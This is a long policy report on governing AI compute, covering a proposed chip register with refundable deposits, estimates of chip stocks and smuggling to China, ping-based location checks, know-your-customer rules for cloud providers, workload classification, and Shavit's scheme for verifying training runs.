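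Suppose an American company designs an AI chip, orders 100,000 of them from a factory in Taiwan and sells them for $40,000 each. OHGOOD's staff would first have to decide whether the chip belongs on the register. Jones would include any chip that could feasibly make up a significant part of the hardware for training a high-risk model. This chip clearly qualifies, but others will be borderline. There is a case for a broad definition, because chips left off the register are hard to find later, while registered chips are easy to remove. However, companies will accept a narrow definition more readily. Manufacturers may also design chips to fall just outside the definition, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 to stay within American limits on exports to China.

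Each chip gets an identifier at the factory. Most manufacturers already give their chips serial numbers, and Jones would start with those if necessary, but anyone can copy a serial number onto another chip. A better identifier would be hard to forge, readable by software, and impossible to remove without disabling the chip or leaving visible damage. Cryptography can provide most of this. The chip holds a secret key that never leaves it. When someone sends the chip a random number, it uses the key to compute a signature, and the register's staff check the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has filed. Nobody can produce the right signature without the secret key. Parts that store keys this way cost less than a dollar, but Jones points out that the key must be on the AI chip's own silicon, because an owner could unplug a separate part and move it to another machine.

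The manufacturer then sends OHGOOD the 100,000 identifiers and the chips' specifications. From this point, every chip has an owner on record.

The manufacturer sells the batch to a company that builds servers, which sells the servers to a cloud company. Each buyer has to confirm the purchase, or a seller could remove chips from its own account by naming a buyer who never received them. Proof also has to come from the buyer, who can request the chips' signatures, because a seller cannot prove that it no longer has a chip. Jones would not expect middlemen to unpack and test every chip, so in practice the first such proof would come from the cloud company. Everyone who opens an account has to prove their identity, name the people who really control the company, and report each sale within about a week.

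The cloud company rents 60,000 of the chips to an AI developer for two years. A register that left out rentals would be badly misleading, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. The cloud company reports the renter and the dates, again within about a week, and corrects them if the contract changes. Customers who rent a few chips by the hour would need a simpler process. Jones suggests that renters could let the cloud company update their accounts automatically, and that low-risk rentals could be recorded with only enough detail for a later investigation.

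After five years the cloud company replaces the batch. It sells 20,000 chips to a dealer, who sells them in small lots to film studios and university departments. The register's staff stop tracking these chips but keep a reference such as the dealer's order number. A buyer's exemption would depend on the type of chip, the quantity and the buyer's behaviour, including any unusual payment methods or recent large purchases of networking equipment. If a large developer later buys many of the exempt chips, it has to put them back on the register.

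The cloud company reports another 3,000 chips as broken. Jones expects few large reports like this, because old AI chips are still worth selling, and wants an investigation whenever many chips disappear at once. These last two steps are the weakest part of the design, because a dishonest owner who wants chips off the register would report them as scrapped or sell them to "small buyers" that it secretly controls. Jones proposes auditing dealers who release large numbers of chips, and an auditor could similarly ask to see the scrapped chips.

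### What a deposit would change

Jones considers several ways to make people comply, including a treaty, national laws, and cutting off companies or countries with poor records. His most unusual idea is a refundable deposit, which the manufacturer would pay at, say, 5% of a new chip's price, and which whoever owned the chip in later years would get back in instalments. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, returned in five yearly payments of $400. For the whole batch, OHGOOD would start with $200 million and pay out $40 million a year.

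Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, worth $17 billion at $25,000 each. A 5% deposit on those chips alone would have come to about $850 million, so a small non-profit would soon be holding billions of dollars.

The deposit would probably work well on an honest but careless owner. For the company with 100,000 chips, $40 million a year would depend on its records, far more than it costs to keep them in order. Unclaimed payments would also alert investigators to missing chips without a search, and random inspections could catch owners who claim money for chips they no longer have.

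The deposit would do much less to deter a smuggler. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). On a $40,000 chip, that is a markup of $20,000 to $40,000 before the smuggler's own costs, and losing the entire deposit would take away only 5% to 10% of that markup. To cancel the markup, the deposit would have to be at least half the price of the chip. Someone who wanted to hide a training run would also lose little. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply a cost of about $2 per H100-hour, so a year's payment of $400 is worth about eight days of computing on one chip. After the fifth payment, the owner has no deposit left to lose, and many first owners will be selling their old chips around that time.

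Honest owners would pay for the scheme too, because they would have to wait to get their deposit back. At 8% interest, five yearly payments of $400 are worth only about $1,600 on the day of purchase, so the scheme would cost them about $400 per chip, or 1% of the price. Jones acknowledges that this would be hardest on start-ups. The main advantage of a deposit is that it needs the cooperation of only a few manufacturers, so it could begin before many countries had reached an agreement.

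### What outsiders can already count

Epoch AI builds its databases of chip sales, owners, users and imports from public information, and no company has to report to it. The databases contain totals and don't track individual chips, but they show how much of what a register would do can be done without one.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that companies mostly do not disclose how many chips they sell, so the researchers estimate the numbers. For Nvidia and AMD, they divide reported revenue among the different chips and work out how many of each it would buy. The figure of 681,000 H100s and H200s has a 90% range of 580,000 to 797,000. The researchers have no comparable revenue figure for Huawei, and according to a note in the data, the Huawei ranges should not be taken "too literally".

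Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, but that rate later slowed to 2.5-fold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

The researchers use chip companies' comments on their customers, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases to estimate who owns the chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the main gaps. Chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server maker, so a chip can count as sold weeks or months before anyone switches it on. Some data centres have several owners, and many chips fall into a category called "Other". The estimates do not show where the chips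 are, and they leave out smuggled ones.

Users need a separate estimate, since so many developers rent. OpenAI has disclosed its computing capacity in terms of electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. For the others, Epoch AI relies more on financial filings, analysts and its own study of data centres. These are its estimates for December 2025:

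| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The range for Google DeepMind is wide because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. The range for SpaceXAI is much narrower, about 12% either way.

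In October 2026 Epoch AI added estimates by country, based on customs records and domestic production. It estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The method works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of them have to cross at least one border (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The same article gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78%. Counted in chips instead of computing power, China's share is about 18%, so the average chip in China is only about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Customs records describe what people declared, so if someone secretly moves a chip on to another country, it may stay in the wrong country's total.

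Data centres are harder to count than sales. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which collected public information on individual clusters, covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Coverage of China is especially poor, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as a lower bound.

These estimates are good enough to compare countries and the largest companies, but they could not reveal a secret project. A cluster of about 11,000 H100s is enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The 90% range for one quarter's sales of H100s and H200s is 217,000 chips wide, so about twenty clusters of that size could go unnoticed within that range. An investigator needs records of individual chips to find one.

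### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling gives a good indication of how well a register would withstand deception. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Caro (2026) contrasts the two statements in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* and argues that Nvidia grew rich partly because it never needed to know where its chips ended up.

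Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The researchers estimated the number in two ways. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing outside China, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. They then multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but each has a wide range. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at anywhere from 10% to 80%.

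In the fifteen months to June 2025, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI servers. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds the gap consistent with smuggling on that scale. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, adds that the gap does not prove diversion, and two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit. Still, the comparison shows why it is useful to have both sides record a sale. Someone apparently misreported shipments to one customs office but not the other, and a researcher could find the discrepancy in public data.

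Cases traced shipment by shipment are often much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million.

In the largest indictment so far, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. At least $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025, according to the indictment. A register that relied on paperwork alone might well have missed this, because the front company was a willing buyer and would have confirmed every purchase. But prosecutors say the company did not have room to store or use so many servers, so it would have had trouble if OHGOOD had asked it to name a data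 centre and show that the chips were running there.

The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025. Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. A register would have made the discrepancy much easier to find. An inspector could have picked ten chips at random from Megaspeed's account and asked to see them. If 50,000 were missing, the chance of all ten being there would have been about 1%.

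Random checks also work when an owner hides a much smaller share. If 1% of a batch of 100,000 chips is missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The owner has to produce the exact chips sampled, so identifiers must be hard to forge. Otherwise, the owner could substitute other chips carrying copied numbers.

### Chips sold before registration

By the end of 2025, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Owners would have to report these chips to a register that started now, and some have good reason not to. Manufacturers' sales records could identify the first buyers, but many chips have since passed through resellers. Older chips may lack a key that proves their identity, so the register would have to rely on serial numbers and inspections.

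If total capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips in use on the day a register opens will make up about 30% of the world's capacity after one year and 9% after two, even if none are thrown away. They will soon matter little to a regulator interested in the largest training runs, but they will matter for longer to one worried about any run above 10^26 FLOP, because 15 million H100-equivalents are enough for more than a thousand clusters of the necessary size. The old chips will remain capable of such runs until they wear out, and better algorithms will let people do more with them.

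### Checking where a chip is

A signature proves that a particular chip exists and can be reached over a network, but not whether it is in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen. Governments have tried several ways of tracking the hardware itself. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that American officials also hid tracking devices in shipments they thought likely to be diverted. These methods can track chips only until someone unpacks the shipment.

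Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), one of the researchers says that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks met all four conditions. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. The researchers would reserve physical inspections for following up suspicious cases.

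A ping-based check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore, can reply in a little over 3 milliseconds, while one in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, needs at least 26. The owner cannot speed up the reply, but can delay it and make the chip seem farther away. Real networks also add delays, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate. The method fails if someone can copy the secret key out of the chip, because any computer near the server could then send the reply.

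IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that location checks are feasible in software alone and fairly cheap, and recommends combining them with a central chip registry. Inspectors need the registry to know which chips should respond to a check, and from where. Without it, they would not notice a chip that never responded.

Congress is considering whether to make location checks compulsory. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require certain advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the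 bill, has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately said the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this to the magazine. The bill's draft would also accept inspections or statements from the companies themselves. Such statements are much weaker evidence than a ping, since a front company would willingly sign a false one.

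Critics of the bill also doubt that location is the right thing to measure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. This is a fair objection to using location checks alone, because Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad without breaking American export rules, and a check would find those chips where they should be. A record of rentals would at least identify the customer. A US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

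Someone also has to act on the results. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, as having extremely constrained resources. Automatic checks would save its officers some work, but every false alarm would give them more.

### A public or a confidential register

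Jones lists four levels of access to the register. Each government could see only the chips in its own country, or all governments that join could see everything. Approved researchers and organisations could also have access, or the register could be open to everyone. He would start from full openness, because it makes hiding harder, helps researchers and lets the public check the body's work. He notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the locations of nuclear reactors.

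Smuggling investigations partly support him. Journalists revealed the Megaspeed discrepancy, and a researcher found the Malaysian one in public trade data. With an open register, competitors and reporters could ask why a small, unknown company suddenly owned 80,000 chips.

The strongest reason to keep a register secret is security. Jones worries that thieves could combine a public register with ship and aircraft tracking data to find valuable shipments, and that a list of locations would help saboteurs. Governments are unlikely to publish where their military or intelligence services keep chips. Companies would also object, because competitors could learn a good deal about their plans from a record of who rents how many chips, and from when.

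According to the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, the bill would instead leave location data with the companies, which would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy, but the company that sold the chips would be the first to judge whether something is wrong, and it may not want to lose a customer.

Jones also fears that openness could feed an arms race if a country saw how far behind it was and tried to catch up. This is no longer much of an argument for keeping national totals secret, because Epoch AI already publishes estimates of them, and a country can see from those that it has 10% to a rival's 72%.

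The register's staff could keep identifiers, addresses and rental contracts confidential, because outsiders cannot estimate them well and criminals could use them. Staff could still show these records to inspectors, and publish each large owner's total after a delay of a few months. Publishing totals would have been enough to expose the warning sign at Megaspeed, which was a difference between two totals.

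## Observing what large clusters are used for

A register could show that an AI developer rents 60,000 chips, but not whether the developer is training a model on them, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. The surest way to find out would be to read the developer's code and data, but those are its most valuable secrets. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer what a cluster is doing from bills, power readings, network traffic and traces left on the chips.

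### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Most frontier developers rent their chips from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments rely on these providers to help regulate AI, much as they rely on banks to detect money laundering and on airlines to check passengers' identities. It describes four roles for providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

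Securing means protecting buildings, networks and stored models against theft. Heim and colleagues think that providers' ordinary precautions, combined with good practice by the customer, will stop most opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers. Record keeping means storing information on who used how much computing power, so that investigators can trace a model to its developer after an accident or a crime. Verifying takes more work, because the provider has to analyse the records. For example, if a customer says it is training several small models, the provider checks that the customer's usage does not look like one large training run. Enforcing means slowing down or cutting off a customer who breaks the rules.

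A provider can fill all of these roles without sending everything it knows to the government. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could keep most records to itself and hand them over only when it finds a violation or receives a legal order. Regulators could still require it to report the largest training runs as they happen.

Providers already collect much of the necessary information for their own purposes. They know a customer's name, billing address and payment details, as well as which chips it rented and for how long. They also measure power consumption and traffic between servers to keep their equipment working, and some record how busy each chip is. They normally cannot look at the customer's code, data or training settings, because contracts forbid it and some systems make it impossible.

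The arrangement works less well for companies such as Google and Meta, which run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company provides to itself, so that companies couldn't avoid the rules by using their own data centres. But such a company would be reporting on itself, so a government that wanted independent evidence would need audits inside the company.

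### Identity checks and a running count

Egan and Heim (2023) describe the record-keeping role in more detail in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Before renting out a very large amount of computing power, a provider would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The customer would also describe in general terms what it wanted the computing power for. The provider would check the answers against government registries and sanctions lists, and report customers who match a profile the government has defined as high-risk. Warning signs could include unclear funding, or an order for far more computing power than the best current models need.

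The checks would apply only above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim would initially set it at about the level of GPT-4. They expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it from the start. Customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, so the provider knows about the order before the work begins. For less predictable customers, the provider would keep a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before passing the checks, the provider would end that customer's access.

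To compare chip-hours with a threshold in FLOP, the provider has to convert them. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, they perform

10,000 × (0.4 × 989×10^12) × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.0×10^25 FLOP,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The total is almost exactly the European Union's threshold. If the provider used that threshold for its count, the first warning would come after about 15 days and the second after about 23.

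The result depends on the assumed speed. At 30% of peak speed the total would be 7.7×10^24 FLOP, and at 50% it would be 1.3×10^25, so this customer could be below or above the European threshold. Heim and colleagues call an estimate based on chips and hours "theoretical" and one based on measurements, such as how busy the chips were, "empirical".

Their own example shows how much such estimates can vary. They write that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, but the calculation above gives only about 38,000. A provider that watched only customers with 60,000 chips or more would therefore miss some that could exceed 10^26 FLOP in that time.

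Even a perfect count of chip-hours includes everything the customer ran. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as its final training run, because developers test and refine their methods first. The count therefore sets an upper limit on the size of any single run with that provider, but the provider cannot tell from it whether the customer carried out one large run, a hundred small ones or no training at all.

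### The American rule for cloud providers

The United States began to make identity checks compulsory for cloud companies' foreign customers but never finished. In 2021, President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to propose such a rule as a defence against cyberattacks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a duty to report foreign customers who train large AI models that could help attackers. The proposal that the Department of Commerce (2024) published on 29 January would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, including those who had nothing to do with AI. The duty also extended to foreign resellers of American cloud services, according to the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

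The i2Coalition, an industry group, objected in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Among other changes, it asked that providers be allowed to rely on what customers certify about their AI models. Providers would then not have to inspect customers' private work, but a dishonest customer's certification is of little use unless someone checks it against other evidence.

The public consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

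Since 19 November 2026, the department's chip export rule has required a licence for advanced chips if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

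To follow the rule, data centres outside the United States will have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers, which is a substantial part of an identity check. But the licence requirement depends on where a customer is based and how much computing power it gets. A regulator interested in dangerous training runs would also need to know what the customer does with that computing power, and to have the same information about American customers.

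### Signs of a training run

A provider can often guess what a customer is doing from how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues call this workload classification. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the internet. The chips would also exchange data regularly, because they combine their results after every training step. When a company serves a finished model, the load rises and falls with the number of requests.

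The network is also informative, because a customer who orders fast connections between thousands of chips probably wants them to work on one task. Biden's order took this into account by limiting its reporting duty for clusters to those with enough computing power and network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

In tests, software can recognise such patterns well. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy at telling apart AI jobs with ten different model designs, after training on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has measurements from more than 3,000 jobs. Other teams achieved similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs, in some cases from power use alone. However, the researchers in these studies had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so recognising jobs in a commercial data centre would probably be harder.

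An error rate of 5% is also a serious problem when few jobs need reporting. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are training runs above a threshold, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the real cases and about 50 of the other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that customers first declare what they intend to run. The software would then check the declaration, and staff would ask questions when the result was unclear.

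Reinforcement learning has made classifying workloads harder since 2024, because a provider may see that a cluster is generating text without knowing whether the text goes to users or back into training. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect this kind of technical data already, but classifiers need up-to-date examples as developers change how they train.

Power is easier for outsiders to observe, because a power company measures it at the edge of the site. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for a long time. Training BLOOM, an early open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. Based on the figures for Amazon's cluster, 10,000 H100s would draw more than 12 megawatts, about 80 times as much.

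Weather and climate simulations, molecular modelling and financial calculations also keep large clusters busy. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based test would misclassify such work as AI training. Power use is also only a rough measure of compute, because it does not rise in exact proportion to the number of operations. A regulator can use power readings to identify sites that deserve a closer look, but the readings would be weak evidence in a case against a site's owner.

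### Shavit's design for checking a training run

A provider's records can show that a customer probably trained a large model, but not what data it used or whether it followed a particular rule. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a method with five main steps for checking such details without giving the inspector the model or the data.

1. At random moments, a chip's built-in software (its firmware) briefly interrupts the work and copies the model parameters in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. It also saves a hash, a short fingerprint of the copy, where the owner cannot change it. In practice no other set of parameters would produce the same hash.
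2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals. It gives the inspector hashes of this record, so that it cannot change the record later without the inspector noticing.
3. The inspector picks some of the developer's chips at random, using records of chip ownership. For each chip, the inspector confirms the serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the saved hashes. A developer who does not want visitors can send the servers to a neutral site.
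4. The developer loads the training record onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training and checks that the results nearly match the saved copies. They cannot match exactly, because chips produce tiny variations each time.
5. Programs on the same cluster check whether the run followed the rules. A rule might limit total compute, forbid certain training data or require approval for models that score too high on a test of dangerous abilities. The inspector learns only the result.

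The design relies on each snapshot containing a lot of information. One chip in a large run holds only a slice of the model, but that slice can have billions of parameters, all shaped by the data and settings used up to that moment. Shavit thinks it would be very hard for a developer to invent a different training history that leads to the same parameter values.

Because a single snapshot can reveal a forbidden run, the inspector needs to examine only a few chips. Suppose an owner of 100,000 chips uses 10,000 of them for a run that continues for 30 days after passing an agreed limit. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 10,000 will have at least one from that period (1 − e^−3). A chip picked at random from the whole stock then has a 9.5% chance of revealing the run. The probability that none of n such chips reveals it is about (1 − 0.095)^n, which first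 falls below 10% at n = 24.

Checking chips worldwide would take far more work. Shavit estimates that catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP with 90% probability would require inspecting about 232,000 chips a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. His estimate assumes a world stock equivalent to 30 million H100s, which the real stock has probably passed. The number of inspections grows roughly in proportion to the stock unless the FLOP threshold also rises.

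### What is still missing

Shavit presents the design as a research plan and lists several problems he could not solve. The most important is that nobody has a proven method for confirming that a training record is genuine. Researchers had worked on the related problem of how a model's trainer could prove ownership of it, but later studies found weaknesses in the early methods. A government checking a rival would need stronger guarantees, because the rival might be willing to spend more on deception than the training cost.

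As a safeguard, developers could be required to commit to their training data before a run begins. This works for text that already exists, but not for the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning. Shavit mentioned this difficulty in 2023, and it has become more serious since.

Owners also use AI chips for scientific work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish this from neural network training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that the owner let them monitor. The design also does not cover chips sold without the necessary security features, small training runs, or copies of finished models.

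Companies would also have to pay for the checks. Each saved copy of a large model can take up terabytes, and a whole training run may have to wait while one chip saves its snapshot. Shavit expects developers to accept an extra cost of 1% of their training budget much more readily than 20%.

Ansari reviewed 20 possible mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each was to practical use. "Near-term" means a mechanism still needs engineering but no fundamental research. The table gives the ratings for the mechanisms most directly related to workloads and shows who is best placed to collect the information.

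| Source of information | Who could collect it | What it can show | Readiness in Ansari's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Provider | Chips rented, hours, upper limit on compute | Usable now |
| Identity checks | Provider | Who the customer is | Near-term |
| Workload classification | Provider | Whether a job is probably AI training | Usable now with honest customers, near-term with dishonest ones |
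| Power readings | Power company or site owner | Whether a large cluster is busy | Usable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
| Counting operations on the chip | Chip owner or inspector | How much calculation took place | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Inspector | Whether a run matches its record | Among the least mature |

Shavit's comparison of snapshots with a training record is the most informative check, but it is a form of proof of training and so one of the furthest from use. Another check would count operations on the chip. H100s already contain counters that engineers use to find faults, but the owner controls the software that reads them, and nobody designed them to withstand a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would take another four years to become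 widespread. If the work began now, the secure versions would be common between 2032 and 2034.

A regulator could use the methods that work today to decide where to ask questions. These methods depend on providers keeping honest records, and nobody has systematically tested how accurate the classifiers remain when a customer tries to disguise its workload. They are therefore better suited to supervising companies within one country than to settling a dispute between rival governments.

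### Privacy and business objections

Critics say that identity checks conflict with privacy law. Goemans and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that makes this objection. Heim and colleagues reply that their proposal concerns a few large companies, whereas laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This answers only part of the objection, because Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers of owners and senior staff. A provider would have to store that information securely even if it had only a dozen such customers.

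Companies worry instead that monitoring could expose their trade secrets. Even without code or data, detailed measurements from individual chips might reveal something about how a developer trains its models. The provider may also be a competitor, as SpaceX is for Anthropic. A rule could limit the provider to basic totals such as chip-hours, but these reveal the least about what a customer is doing.

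Confidential computing may eventually offer a better compromise. Some chips, including the H100, can run a program in a protected area that even the data centre's owner cannot see into. The chip can then confirm a specific fact, for example that the developer ran a certain safety test, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested this use commercially. Until someone does, the technology will mostly make it harder for providers to see what their customers are doing.

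Providers also fear losing business to countries without such checks, so Egan and Heim want the United States to agree on common standards with its partners. Cost is another concern, since American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime. Egan and Heim expect their computing scheme to cost much less, because it would involve only a few well-funded providers and the very largest customers.

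Banking also suggests that reporting rules need enforcement. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Cloud companies may be just as reluctant to report customers who pay them billions of dollars, so Egan and Heim recommend rewards for whistleblowers and substantial fines for companies that fail to report.

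Each provider sees only the computing power it sells, so calculating a customer's total may require information from several providers. Competition law can restrict rivals from sharing this information. Egan and Heim point out that American authorities have accepted the sharing of information about cyberattacks, and suggest official guidance or a new law to allow similar sharing about compute use. Cryptography could also help, since two companies can use it to find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

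The privacy objection is stronger when regulators want to monitor how finished models are used. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that identity checks for training cover a few long jobs, whereas a popular model receives huge numbers of short requests, many of them from other programs. Those requests can contain medical questions, business plans or private messages. Goemans and colleagues consider a system that would save a user's records only after an accurate automatic filter found signs of serious misuse, such as work on a pathogen. They doubt that this would be legal and affordable at the necessary scale, and say that nobody has yet studied its feasibility in depth.

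## Reports on how AI companies divide their compute

Cloud records and power readings give a regulator clues about individual jobs. Some researchers and lawmakers now want AI companies to produce regular allocation reports, which would cover all of their compute and state how much goes to research, to customers and to everything else. In November 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, proposed allocation reports checked by an outside auditor. He calls these verified compute allocation disclosures (VCADs) and proposed them as a first step towards pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. Within a month, a California senator had put a version of the idea into a bill.

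### Final runs are a small part of research spending

Before the final training run that a compute threshold measures, a company tests ideas in smaller runs, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same comparison for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the research spending that they disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

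| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock market filings, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They took the training compute of each released model and converted it into money:

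cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

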